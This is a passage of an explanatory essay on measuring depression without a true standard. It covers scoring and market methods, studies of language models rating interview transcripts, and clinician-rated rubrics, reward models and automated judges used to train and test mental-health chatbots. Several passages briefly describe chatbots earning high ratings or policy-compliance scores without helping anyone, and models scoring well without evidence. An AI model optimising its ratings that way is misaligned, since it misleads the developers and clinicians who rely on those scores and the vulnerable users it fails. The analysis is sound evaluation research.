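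This scoring method rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose a large group of clinicians read about a patient. They know that either 60% or 20% of the group would diagnose depression, and at first they consider the two equally likely. A clinician who would diagnose it then has reason to think 60% is more likely, and expects 50% of the others to agree. One who wouldn't diagnose it expects only 33% of the others to say yes. If everyone else is honest, both can expect a higher score for giving their real opinion. The first can expect about 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no, while the second can expect −0.28 for yes and 0.05 for no.

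An honest opinion can still be wrong, but people's predictions of each other's answers sometimes reveal a mistake that most of them make. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it. Suppose 60% of clinicians diagnose depression in the woman with the baby because of her questionnaire total, and they expect 80% to agree. The other 40% don't diagnose it because they have noticed the baby, but they expect 70% to overlook it. On average, the clinicians predict that 24% will say she doesn't have depression. The actual figure is 40%, so the method selects the minority's answer. It works here because the minority can predict the majority's mistake. If nobody had noticed the baby, no method of scoring the answers could have revealed the mistake.

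The choice of question matters at least as much as the scoring. Clinicians could honestly answer no to "Does she have depression?" and yes to "Does she need help?". The Bayesian truth serum scoring method can encourage honest answers to either question, but it can't determine which one a clinic should ask.

A third method relies on later events. In a prediction market, people bet on whether something will happen, and the market pays out when the outcome is known. An ordinary market can't handle a bet on whether the woman has depression, because no event would settle it. In *Latent variables for prediction markets*, the pseudonymous blogger tailcalled suggests letting traders bet on a latent variable and paying them according to how well they forecast the joint pattern of several indicators.

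For the woman with the baby, the indicators might be whether, in six months, she scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, whether a clinician diagnoses depression, and whether she has missed more than two weeks of work. Suppose the market starts by giving each indicator an independent 50% chance, so each of the eight possible patterns has a probability of 12.5%. One trader thinks the indicators depend on a latent variable with two equally likely states. In one state each indicator has a 90% chance of occurring, and in the other it has a 10% chance. Each indicator still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability that all three occur rises to 36.5%, as does the probability that none do. The trader's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the pattern that actually occurs. If all three indicators occur, or none do, the trader gains log(0.365/0.125) = 1.07.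 If the results are mixed, the trader loses 1.02.

A second trader believes the woman is depressed and raises the probability of the first state from 50% to 90%. This trader will gain 0.59 if all three indicators occur and lose 1.60 if none does, and nobody has to decide whether she was depressed. Tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, and preferably many more, because with only two there is no way to tell which is more closely related to the latent variable.

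The market rewards traders for predicting which indicators will occur together. It would have paid them the same if its creator had called the latent variable "exhaustion" instead of "depression". If the creator had chosen different indicators, such as how often the woman wakes at night, how tired she feels and whether she is late for work, traders could have made money just by predicting when the baby would sleep through the night.

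Tailcalled built a demonstration of the idea but later became less enthusiastic about it, suspecting that people need a way to trace outcomes to their causes more than a way to predict them. The woman's doctor needs to know why she is exhausted, and a market might correctly forecast that she will still be exhausted in six months without anyone learning the cause.

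## Experiments with language models that rate depression

Researchers now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to rate depression from interview transcripts. Unlike a psychiatrist, a model can rate the same transcript hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier ratings. Researchers can therefore change one detail of the procedure, such as the wording of the instructions, and measure the effect on the score.

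### 880 ways to rate the same interview

Lin used transcripts of interviews in which 189 adults talked to an animated character that a human operator controlled from another room. Each participant had filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 57 of them (30%) scored 10 or more. Lin gave the transcripts to 11 open models, which anyone can download and run, and had each estimate the participants' PHQ-8 scores.

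Anyone who uses a model in this way has to make several choices, and Lin tried many combinations of them. Lin used five sets of instructions, including one to rate the participant as an experienced psychiatrist would and one to rate any symptom the participant hadn't mentioned as absent. The transcript contained either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation. Lin had the model answer with digits from 0 to 3, with letters from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day", or with the same letters in reverse.

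Lin also used two scoring rules. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for poor sleep. One rule takes the most likely score, 3, and the other takes the probability-weighted average, 2. Five instructions, three answer formats and two scoring rules make 30 combinations, and asking directly for the total score adds another ten. With two versions of the transcript and 11 models, that makes 880 raters.

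Some of the 880 raters gave every participant a total of 10 or more, which counts as a positive result, and others gave no participant a total that high, so no participant got the same result from all of them. One participant, whose own PHQ-8 total was 5, got a positive result from half of the raters.

To find out where the variation in scores came from, Lin analyzed the 330 raters that rated each symptom by its average and added up the ratings. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because the answer format affected some models differently from others, and 8.1% because models disagreed about how participants compared with each other. Participants accounted for at most 31% of the variance, counting every component that involves them.

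The 10.5% is in effect an intraclass correlation of 0.105, which is very low. Averaging the scores of all 11 models over every instruction and format raises it to 0.53. The equivalent figures for ranking participants are higher, at about 0.34 for a single rater and 0.82 for the average, because a model that adds five points to everyone's score doesn't change their order.

These percentages depend on which models Lin included. The smallest model typically flagged 99% of participants and ranked them only slightly better than chance, so few clinics would consider using it. But the choice of model still explained 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as the participants did when Lin left out any one developer's models. In 86 new interviews, where software controlled the character and transcribed the speech, model choice explained 26.2% of the variance and participants explained 13.0%.

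### Similar accuracy, different decisions

One might hope to solve the problem by using only accurate raters. Of the 880 raters, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70 against the participants' own PHQ-8 results, but two of these drawn at random still disagreed on whether to flag 40% of participants. The table shows what two models with nearly equal AUCs would do in typical configurations with 100 people like those in the study, 30 of whom score 10 or more on the questionnaire:

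| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Flagged, questionnaire positive | 16 | 29 |
| Flagged, questionnaire negative | 8 | 51 |
| Missed, questionnaire positive | 14 | 1 |

AUC doesn't measure this difference. If one model gives everyone five points more than another, the two have the same AUC, but with a cutoff of 10, the higher-scoring model also flags everyone the other scores between 5 and 9. In Lin's data, the average amount by which a rater's scores exceeded people's PHQ-8 scores almost completely determined how many people it flagged. Near the middle of the range, each extra point added about 13 flagged people per 100.

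Seemingly trivial details could shift the scores by several points. When answer option A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of participants flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points, and for one model by 85. Running one of the models in a compressed form with different software typically changed 21% of its decisions. A hospital's software update could therefore change a patient's score even if the patient's condition stayed the same.

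Disagreement was much lower, at 12%, among the 75 raters with an AUC, sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.70. But Lin could identify those raters only because all the participants had filled in the questionnaire, and a clinic that has everyone's questionnaires has less need of a model. Lin also chose 44 raters with sensible settings, such as plain instructions and answers in digits, without looking at how well they did, and these 44 raters disagreed on 31% of participants.

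### What 40 questionnaires can repair

If raters disagree mainly because some are more generous than others, a clinic could correct its rater by giving the questionnaire to a few patients and adjusting the cut-off. To see how much this could help, it is useful to split disagreement into two parts. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of people that two raters flag,

$$P(\text{disagree}) = |p_A - p_B| + 2\min\{P(\text{only A flags}),\ P(\text{only B flags})\}$$

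Suppose A flags 24 of 100 people and B flags 80. If B's 80 include all of A's 24, they disagree on 56 people. If A flags two people whom B doesn't, B must flag 58 whom A doesn't, and they disagree on 60. Of these 60 disagreements, 56 arise because B flags 56 more people than A, and the other four because A and B choose different people.

Among Lin's 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, differences in how many participants they flagged accounted for 38 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement. The stricter raters mostly flagged a subset of the participants that the more generous raters flagged. Adjusting the cut-offs would still not remove nearly all the disagreement, because a rater that flags nearly everyone has little room to flag different people. When Lin made the raters flag equal numbers, two raters still disagreed on 18% of participants. If a clinic had 30 appointments for every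 100 patients, replacing one rater with another would change about nine of the 30 names.

Lin then tested the correction with 40 randomly chosen participants. For each rater that reached an AUC of 0.70 on these 40, Lin set a new cut-off that flagged about as many of them as the questionnaire did, and applied it to everyone else. Agreement with the questionnaire rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. Using 80 participants instead of 40 didn't change the disagreement. A new cut-off changes how many people a rater flags but not how it ranks them, so giving the questionnaire to more participants can't remove the remaining disagreement.

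The 75% accuracy is only slightly better than the roughly 70% a rater would have achieved by flagging nobody, because about 70% of the participants had a negative questionnaire result. The correction also lowered the typical rater's sensitivity from 83% to 56%, since most raters had been flagging too many people. With a cut-off that flagged at least 80% of the positive cases among the 40, sensitivity was 78%, but accuracy was only 68% and raters disagreed on 27% of people. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad the clinic thinks it is to miss someone.

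The models also didn't help estimate how common depression was. Lin could estimate the share of positive participants from the 40 questionnaires alone, with a 95% interval about 25 percentage points wide. Intervals that also used a model's ratings of all participants were about 27 points wide.

Corrections can also fail in a new setting. Lin calculated each rater's average over-rating in the original interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores in the 86 new ones. This lowered the typical share of participants flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who were positive on the questionnaire. Keeping the adjusted cut-offs worked better, with 37% flagged. Lin added all these recalibration analyses after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

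A clinic might instead treat disagreement as a warning and let a model decide only when at least 80% of the recalibrated raters agree. This rule covered 71% of participants, and the majority rating was correct for 86% of them. But it left out nearly half of the people who were positive on the questionnaire and only about a fifth of the others, so someone would still have to assess many of the patients most likely to need help.

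### Why consistent ratings can still be wrong

Psychologists often use alpha to check how consistent the answers to a questionnaire are. The language models typically had a high alpha, 0.91. But raters with more consistent scores were no more likely to agree with the participants' questionnaires. Across raters, the correlation between alpha and AUC was 0.02, and in the new interviews it was −0.06.

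Alpha doesn't measure whether a model's overall impression of a participant is accurate. Suppose a model rates every symptom by how much the participant talks, so a talkative person gets 3 for each symptom and a quiet person gets 0. Alpha would be 1, even though the ratings would measure talkativeness rather than depression. This example is extreme, but Lin found slight evidence of the same problem, since talkative participants were flagged more often than others with the same PHQ-8 total.

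Rewording the instructions was a better check. Raters whose scores stayed similar under different instructions tended to have higher AUCs, with a correlation of 0.71. This makes sense because a score that changes with the instructions can't depend only on the participant. But a model that counted words would pass this check too. When Lin used the check to choose each model's best settings, the results were about as good as those from asking for digits with a fixed, neutral instruction.

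The ratings may also measure general distress. Only 4% of the raters correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The two questionnaires correlated at 0.84 among these participants, so it would have been hard to show that even an excellent measure of depression was specific to depression. But among people below the PHQ-8 cut-off, those with more PTSD symptoms were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 totals would predict, which is some evidence that the models were responding to more than depression.

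### When the model reads the answers it has to predict

Some studies report much better results. To find out why, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, interviewed 110 people, mostly students, twice in one session. The first interview covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions about the DSM symptoms of depression and the problems they cause. The number of yeses was the criterion, the score that the models had to predict. Three models predicted it from the transcript of each interview separately, and also estimated participants' PHQ-9 scores. The table shows the correlations:

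| Model | Criterion, from diagnostic interview | Criterion, from life history | PHQ-9, from diagnostic interview | PHQ-9, from life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The diagnostic interview seems far more informative only when the models predict the interview's own score. Li and colleagues explain this by criterion contamination, which occurs when the outcome a model predicts comes partly from the same information that the model uses. For example, if a student tells the interviewer that she has been tired nearly every day, the interviewer records a yes, and a model that reads the transcript predicts a yes. The two will agree whether she is depressed, exaggerating or tired from exams.

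Suppose that what people say in an interview correlates at 0.7 with how depressed they are. An interviewer and a model each score what people say, with correlations of 0.95 and independent errors. Their scores will correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, but each will correlate with depression at only 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. The correlation between their scores measures how closely the model matches the interviewer in scoring the transcript, which is why Li and colleagues call it a measure of reliability and not of validity. It is still the right measure for a clinic that only wants to automate the scoring of its interviews.

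The comparison with the PHQ-9 has some weaknesses. The models estimated PHQ-9 scores from a separate prompt that listed its questions, so the last two columns of the table are based on different predictions from the first two. The interviewers' scores correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58, so the models had little room to do better from the diagnostic interview. When Li and colleagues correlated people's ranks instead of their scores, the diagnostic interview kept a modest advantage for all three models (0.61 against 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo, for example).

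The life-history results are encouraging for overall severity, but not for individual symptoms. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred a particular symptom from someone's life history, the diagnostic interview confirmed it only 37% of the time. A common mistake was to treat distress as current when people had described it as past. Some apparent mistakes were due to the interview. One student said that she ate healthily and wasn't a picky eater, so the model reasonably inferred that her appetite was normal, but she reported a change in appetite in the diagnostic interview.

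The interviews partly overlapped, because interviewers also asked about sleep and appetite during the life history. Leaving out either symptom barely changed the correlations, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. A bigger limitation is that the students were mostly well, with an average of 1.8 yeses out of ten, so the study provides little evidence about patients with severe depression.

### Right answers without evidence

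A model can also get a symptom right when the transcript contains no information about it. If most people in a study have a normal appetite, a model can guess "normal" for someone who never mentioned food and usually be right. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often this happens. It examined whether transcripts of interviews with 343 people contained enough evidence to say that each person did or didn't have each of eight symptoms. A statement counted as evidence only if it was about the participant rather than a relative, concerned the right period, and wasn't withdrawn later.

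In 82.8% of the 2,744 combinations of person and symptom, the evidence was absent or only partial. The interviews came from two collections. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of cases in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but in only 1.9% of cases in an English-language set called E-DAIC. E-DAIC appears to consist of the same interviews that Lin used. The two parts of Lin's study total 275 interviews, and Xu and colleagues also started with 275, of which they processed 271.

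This may help to explain why Lin's raters disagreed so much. If a participant never mentions appetite, a model has to guess, and the guess can depend on the model and its instructions. When Lin told models to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, the typical share of participants they flagged fell by 27 percentage points. The transcripts are still useful, since Lin's best raters reached AUCs of 0.88. If someone says they have started seeing a therapist for depression, that is good evidence of a high total score, but it doesn't show whether they ate properly in the past two weeks.

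Xu and colleagues then tested three small commercial models on 87 of the combinations. When given a direct question, each model agreed with the recorded score in 52 cases, and all three agreed with it in the same 42 cases. The transcript supported the answer in eight of those 42 and supported the opposite answer in another six, where the models were counted as correct despite contradicting what the participant had said. Across all models and four kinds of prompt, between 69% and 97% of correct answers lacked sufficient evidence.

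Asking the models to quote evidence first didn't help. Allowing them to decline when the evidence was insufficient reduced the number of unsupported correct answers, but they then answered only 34% to 68% of the questions, and at least 69% of their correct answers were still unsupported. These figures mainly reflect how little evidence the interviews contain. If 83% of all cases lack sufficient evidence, a model that agrees with the recorded score will usually do so without sufficient evidence. The results don't show how the models arrived at their answers.

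There are also reasons to doubt the standard for sufficient evidence, which Xu and colleagues produced by using a form of latent class analysis to combine the judgements of three language models. To create cases with known answers, the researchers inserted or deleted statements. The language models' success rates on these cases were 4% to 28%, compared with 80% to 92% for people. Another language model had reformatted the English transcripts, and nobody checked whether it had preserved their meaning.

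However, two people who didn't know the models' judgements also assessed 120 of the combinations, and a third settled their disagreements. The final human judgements matched the language models' combined judgement 76.5% of the time. Rescoring with the human judgements lowered the average share of correct answers without sufficient evidence only from 81.8% to 79.1%. The overall finding is therefore more trustworthy than any single judgement about a transcript.

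### Larger models and human raters

Better models would probably reduce some of these problems. The terms for using the interviews required Lin to process them on a local computer, which ruled out the most capable commercial models. Lin instead used models with between 1 and 21 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and read off the probability of each answer without letting the models reason first. Among these, larger models ranked participants considerably better, but the share of participants flagged still varied a lot with the settings, from 1% to 82% for the second-largest model.

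Lin cites two studies from 2026 in which language models reached intraclass correlations of about 0.75 with trained raters when rating interviews about psychosis and schizophrenia. Those results are compatible with Lin's, because such studies usually test only a few configurations, and Lin's best raters were accurate too. But a model may agree with a trained rater partly because both rely on the same answers, as in the students' diagnostic interviews.

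No clinicians rated Lin's transcripts, so we can't say whether they would have agreed more than the models did. When the models flagged equal numbers of people, they disagreed 18% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. Clinicians in the DSM-5 field trials had a kappa of only 0.28, but they interviewed patients separately, sometimes days apart, whereas the models read identical transcripts and so had fewer reasons to disagree. A fairer comparison would give clinicians and models the same transcripts, much as researchers showed psychiatrists the same videotapes in 1971.

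### Which findings need a true state of depression?

Machine-learning researchers often call the labels they train or test a model on "ground truth". *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (Laban, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to fields such as surveying, where people check aerial photographs by taking measurements on site. Nobody can check a depression score this way, so Laban and colleagues prefer the term "gold standard", with the understanding that such a standard contains some errors.

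Many of the findings about language models don't require a standard for measuring depression. Someone who thinks depression is a meaningless category can still accept that reversing the answer letters changes the results, or that the choice of model explains more of the variance than the participants do. The 40% disagreement between raters depends partly on the PHQ-8, because Lin used it to choose which raters to include, but the figures for all 880 raters (44%) and for the 44 with sensible settings (31%) don't.

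Other findings need a reference standard but not a true state of depression. These include the AUCs, the improvement from recalibration, and the correlations in the study of students. Mistral 7B missed one positive questionnaire result and Qwen2.5 7B missed 14, which is true even if the questionnaire is wrong about some of those people. The claim that Mistral is better at finding depression needs further argument, as does the claim that a correlation of 0.55 between a life history and the PHQ-9 shows that both measure depression. They might both measure general distress, or how willing someone is to talk about their problems.

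Disagreement between raters nevertheless limits their average accuracy, even if nobody knows who is depressed. When two raters disagree about a person, one of them must be wrong under any definition that classifies the person as either depressed or not depressed. If they disagree on 40% of people, their error rates must add up to at least 40%. The 540 raters therefore can't have been more than 80% accurate on average under any such definition. Recalibration reduced disagreement to 20%, which raises the limit to 90%.

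The raters disagreed about clear cases as well as borderline ones, where there may be no fact to get wrong. Of the 189 participants, 86 had a PHQ-8 total of 4 or less, so by their own account they had at most two symptoms on more than half the days. They wouldn't have depression even under a definition that required only four symptoms. On average, 35% of the 540 raters flagged them. Unless many of these participants were hiding their symptoms, those raters were wrong about them under every admissible definition. Making the raters flag equal numbers of participants reduced the average disagreement about these people from 44% to 9%, but the average for participants with totals of 15 or more was still 25%.

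## Clinicians' ratings as the target for training chatbots

Depressed people also write to chatbots, and companies ask clinicians how the chatbots should reply. If the woman with the six-week-old baby types, "I'm so tired I can't do this any more," a chatbot could sympathize, suggest that someone else take the night feeds, or ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide. Clinicians may disagree about which reply is best, and there is no independent test for a good reply, just as there is none for depression. Following up with her wouldn't show which reply was best, because nobody could know how she would have fared after a different one.

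### How a judgement becomes a target

Developers usually start with a rubric, a scoring guide that describes good and bad replies. Clinicians help write it and then rate sample replies. Developers can use the ratings to train a chatbot, test it, or both.

A common way to train a chatbot on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies to the same message, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its replies score highly with the reward model. A typical reward model gives each reply a number $r$ and assumes that

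$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If clinicians prefer A to B in two-thirds of comparisons, the gap between the reward model's scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$, is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The gap is the same whether every clinician is torn and picks A two times out of three, or two-thirds of clinicians always pick A and the rest always pick B.

A few experts can have a lot of influence on how a chatbot behaves. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialized task.

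Clinicians can't read every reply during testing, so developers often use another language model as a judge to rate replies with the rubric. They can check a sample of its ratings against clinicians' ratings. A high score from the judge is good evidence that a chatbot is safe only if the judge applies the rubric as clinicians would and the rubric describes replies that help people.

### OpenAI's October 2025 update

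OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company used clinicians' judgements to change ChatGPT. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the safety of replies from different models, and others analyzed replies or gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to sensitive conversations and the replies it does and doesn't want. The guides covered severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Depression had no category of its own because OpenAI thought its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases.

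OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its taxonomies had become 65% to 80% less common. It reported three kinds of evidence:

| Area | Estimated fall in real use | Compliant replies in automated tests, before and after | Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27%, 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77%, 91% | 52% |
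| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50%, 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' results are less impressive than the others, but the columns are not directly comparable. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the previous version of GPT-5. The tests also used conversations that OpenAI had chosen because they were difficult. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies in OpenAI's tests by checking whether company policy disallowed them. A score of 92% therefore means that a language model, not a clinician, found no violation in 92% of the replies.

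The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI defines agreement as how often experts reach the same conclusion about whether a reply is desirable, so these percentages aren't corrected for chance. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", a label that researchers also use for chance-corrected statistics, but it doesn't report one.

Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) could be respectable or very low, depending on how many replies the clinicians judged undesirable. If each clinician judged half the replies undesirable, 71% to 77% agreement would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each judged only 20% undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the split may have been fairly even, but it didn't publish the numbers needed to check.

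Disagreement of this size can make an improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose the true share of undesirable replies fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, and each clinician judged 85% of replies correctly, with independent errors. Two clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. They would call 43% of the old replies and 22% of the new ones undesirable, a drop of 49%. Clinicians' random errors might therefore explain part of the difference between their results and the headline figure.

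But errors that clinicians share could make the improvement look larger than it was. The clinicians who wrote ideal replies came from the same network as those who rated the new model. If most of them liked a certain kind of reply for no good reason, the model could have learned to produce it and earned better ratings without helping anyone more.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

A message can be harmless on its own and worrying after an earlier one. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. If the woman with the baby had written last week that she wanted to die, ChatGPT could take that into account when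 she says tonight that she can't do this any more. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create the notes, how much earlier conversation to cover and how long the model should consider them.

OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It didn't give the rates before and after, so the rate could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also didn't say how often clinicians agreed about which responses were safe.

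OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) reports tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over many turns. In the self-harm tests, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages violated OpenAI's policy, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. It planned to investigate the difference.

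Clinicians still influence these scores, but mostly by advising on the policy. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's mental health scores for an earlier model measured only whether the model violated that policy. A chatbot could get a perfect score with replies that the policy allowed but a clinician would consider cold or useless.

### Two panels of clinicians

Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether clinicians can agree on what a good reply is. Jafari and colleagues had four chatbots each reply to 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Three psychiatrists rated all 360 replies on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and was only 0.087 for how clearly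 a reply stated the chatbot's limits. Under the guidelines the study used, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed a good deal about every topic. On a five-point scale, their ratings were on average 0.60 points from their mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only 0.14 points. The researchers say that replies about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations produced just as much as those about suicidal thoughts.

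In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested a method called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). Language models played users with different levels of suicide risk and had a total of 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. For each dimension, they chose "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

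Both teams calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle more than two raters. (It is not the alpha that psychologists use to check whether answers to a questionnaire are consistent.) In the VERA-MH study, pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 16.96%. Two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would have disagreed about 72.2% of the time. Alpha is therefore

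$$1 - \frac{0.1696}{0.722} \approx 0.77$$

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Subject | Ten kinds of risk | Suicide risk |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Six psychologists, counselors and therapists |
| Rating form | Eight five-point scales | 30 specific items, converted to five ratings |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
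| Alpha over all ratings | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The choice of statistic can't explain the gap, because the same statistic, alpha, was 0.15 in one study and 0.77 in the other. Chance agreement can't explain VERA-MH's good result either, since its clinicians agreed 83% of the time with four categories, while OpenAI's agreed 71% to 77% of the time with only two.

### Why one panel agreed and the other did not

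The rating forms are probably the biggest difference. Jafari and colleagues' scale for boundaries combined several questions into one rating. A reply deserved a 2 if it had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 if it clearly stated the chatbot's role and recommended professional care when warranted. If a chatbot sensibly tells the woman with the baby to see her doctor but doesn't mention that it is an AI, its reply fits neither description.

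The psychiatrists scored such replies differently. Rater C gave a high score only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

The VERA-MH form has separate questions about such details. A reply counts as suboptimal if it fails to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and as potentially harmful if it encourages them to rely on AI instead of people. Two clinicians can therefore fill in the form the same way even if one thinks the reminder is essential and the other thinks it is pointless. The rubric's developers had already decided how much the reminder matters, using research, clinical guidelines, and comments from outside experts and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

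The replies that Jafari and colleagues used may also have been too similar, which lowers an intraclass correlation (ICC). For example, if the replies have a variance of 0.25 and the psychiatrists' disagreements add 0.75, the ICC is 0.25. If adding some terrible and some excellent replies raised the variance between replies to 2.25, the ICC would be 0.75, even though the psychiatrists disagreed as much as before. The replies in the study mostly received good ratings for harm, with averages between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5. The VERA-MH ratings varied more, with 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal and 24% potentially harmful.

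Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.20 for boundaries, which they describe as disagreement worse than chance. Similarity between replies also makes this result easier to explain. Alpha can be negative even if C doesn't dislike the particular replies that A likes. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, they would always disagree, while two ratings drawn at random from all their ratings would disagree only half the time. Alpha would be about −1, although neither psychiatrist had ranked any reply above another.

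The VERA-MH clinicians also had more help, since they received feedback after each set of 30 conversations as well as initial training. Alpha was 0.81 after the first set and 0.77 after all three, so the feedback didn't increase agreement, though it may have kept the clinicians' ratings from diverging. Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration sessions can make experts conform to each other instead of judging independently. The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the method. Bentley and colleagues, who also work there, acknowledge that shared training and company culture may have increased agreement.

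Finally, the psychiatrists rated a single reply without seeing what happened next. One psychiatrist described having to imagine who was receiving it, and said a colleague might imagine someone different. A 20-turn conversation at least shows how the simulated user responds. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

Clinicians can still disagree seriously when alpha is 0.77. In 27.5% of the cases where two VERA-MH clinicians disagreed, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This can happen because the most serious problem determines the rating. If two clinicians think a chatbot handled a conversation well, but only one notices that it gave no valid 24-hour crisis line, their ratings for guidance to human care will be at opposite extremes.

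### What automated judges can rate

Bentley and colleagues gave the same form to GPT-4o and compared its ratings with the majority rating of the three clinicians. Alpha was 0.81, and three other language models reached between 0.77 and 0.82. GPT-4o agreed with the majority more than the clinicians agreed with each other, but that doesn't make it a better rater, because taking a majority removes some individual mistakes and so makes the ratings easier to match. With GPT-4o added as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone.

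The judges were less reliable at catching the most harmful behavior. When most clinicians thought a chatbot's behavior had high potential for harm, the judges agreed in 77% to 85% of cases. By these clinicians' standard, a developer who relied on one of the judges would miss roughly one serious problem in five.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, examined which qualities automated judges rate reliably. Their MentalAlign-70k collection contains 1,000 requests for mental health support, each with one reply by a person and nine by language models. Human experts and four automated judges rated all 10,000 replies on seven attributes from 1 to 5, giving 70,000 ratings from the experts and 70,000 from each judge. The second column of the table shows how closely the judges' rankings of the models matched the experts'. The third also penalizes judges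 whose scores are generally too high or too low.

| Attribute | ICC for order | ICC for actual scores | Experts' average for worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 0.48–0.84 | 3.07, 4.51 |
| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 0.68–0.92 | 3.32, 4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 0.29–0.50 | 3.62, 4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 0.39–0.74 | 3.20, 4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 0.18–0.81 | 4.07, 4.89 |
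| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 0.14–0.74 | 4.08, 4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 0.12–0.60 | 4.46, 4.96 |

The judges' ratings agreed most with the experts' on guidance and informativeness. The judges ranked models by empathy almost as well, but scored them 0.58 to 0.82 points too high. A developer could correct for this by subtracting a constant. Badawi and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet automate judgements of safety, where even the rankings were unreliable.

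The results on safety may also be poor because the models were nearly tied, as the last column shows, which makes them hard to rank. The experts thought all nine were fairly safe, and the models' average ratings differed by only half a point, compared with about a point and a half for guidance. The results therefore don't show that a judge would overlook a plainly dangerous reply, but they give no reason to trust it to notice one either.

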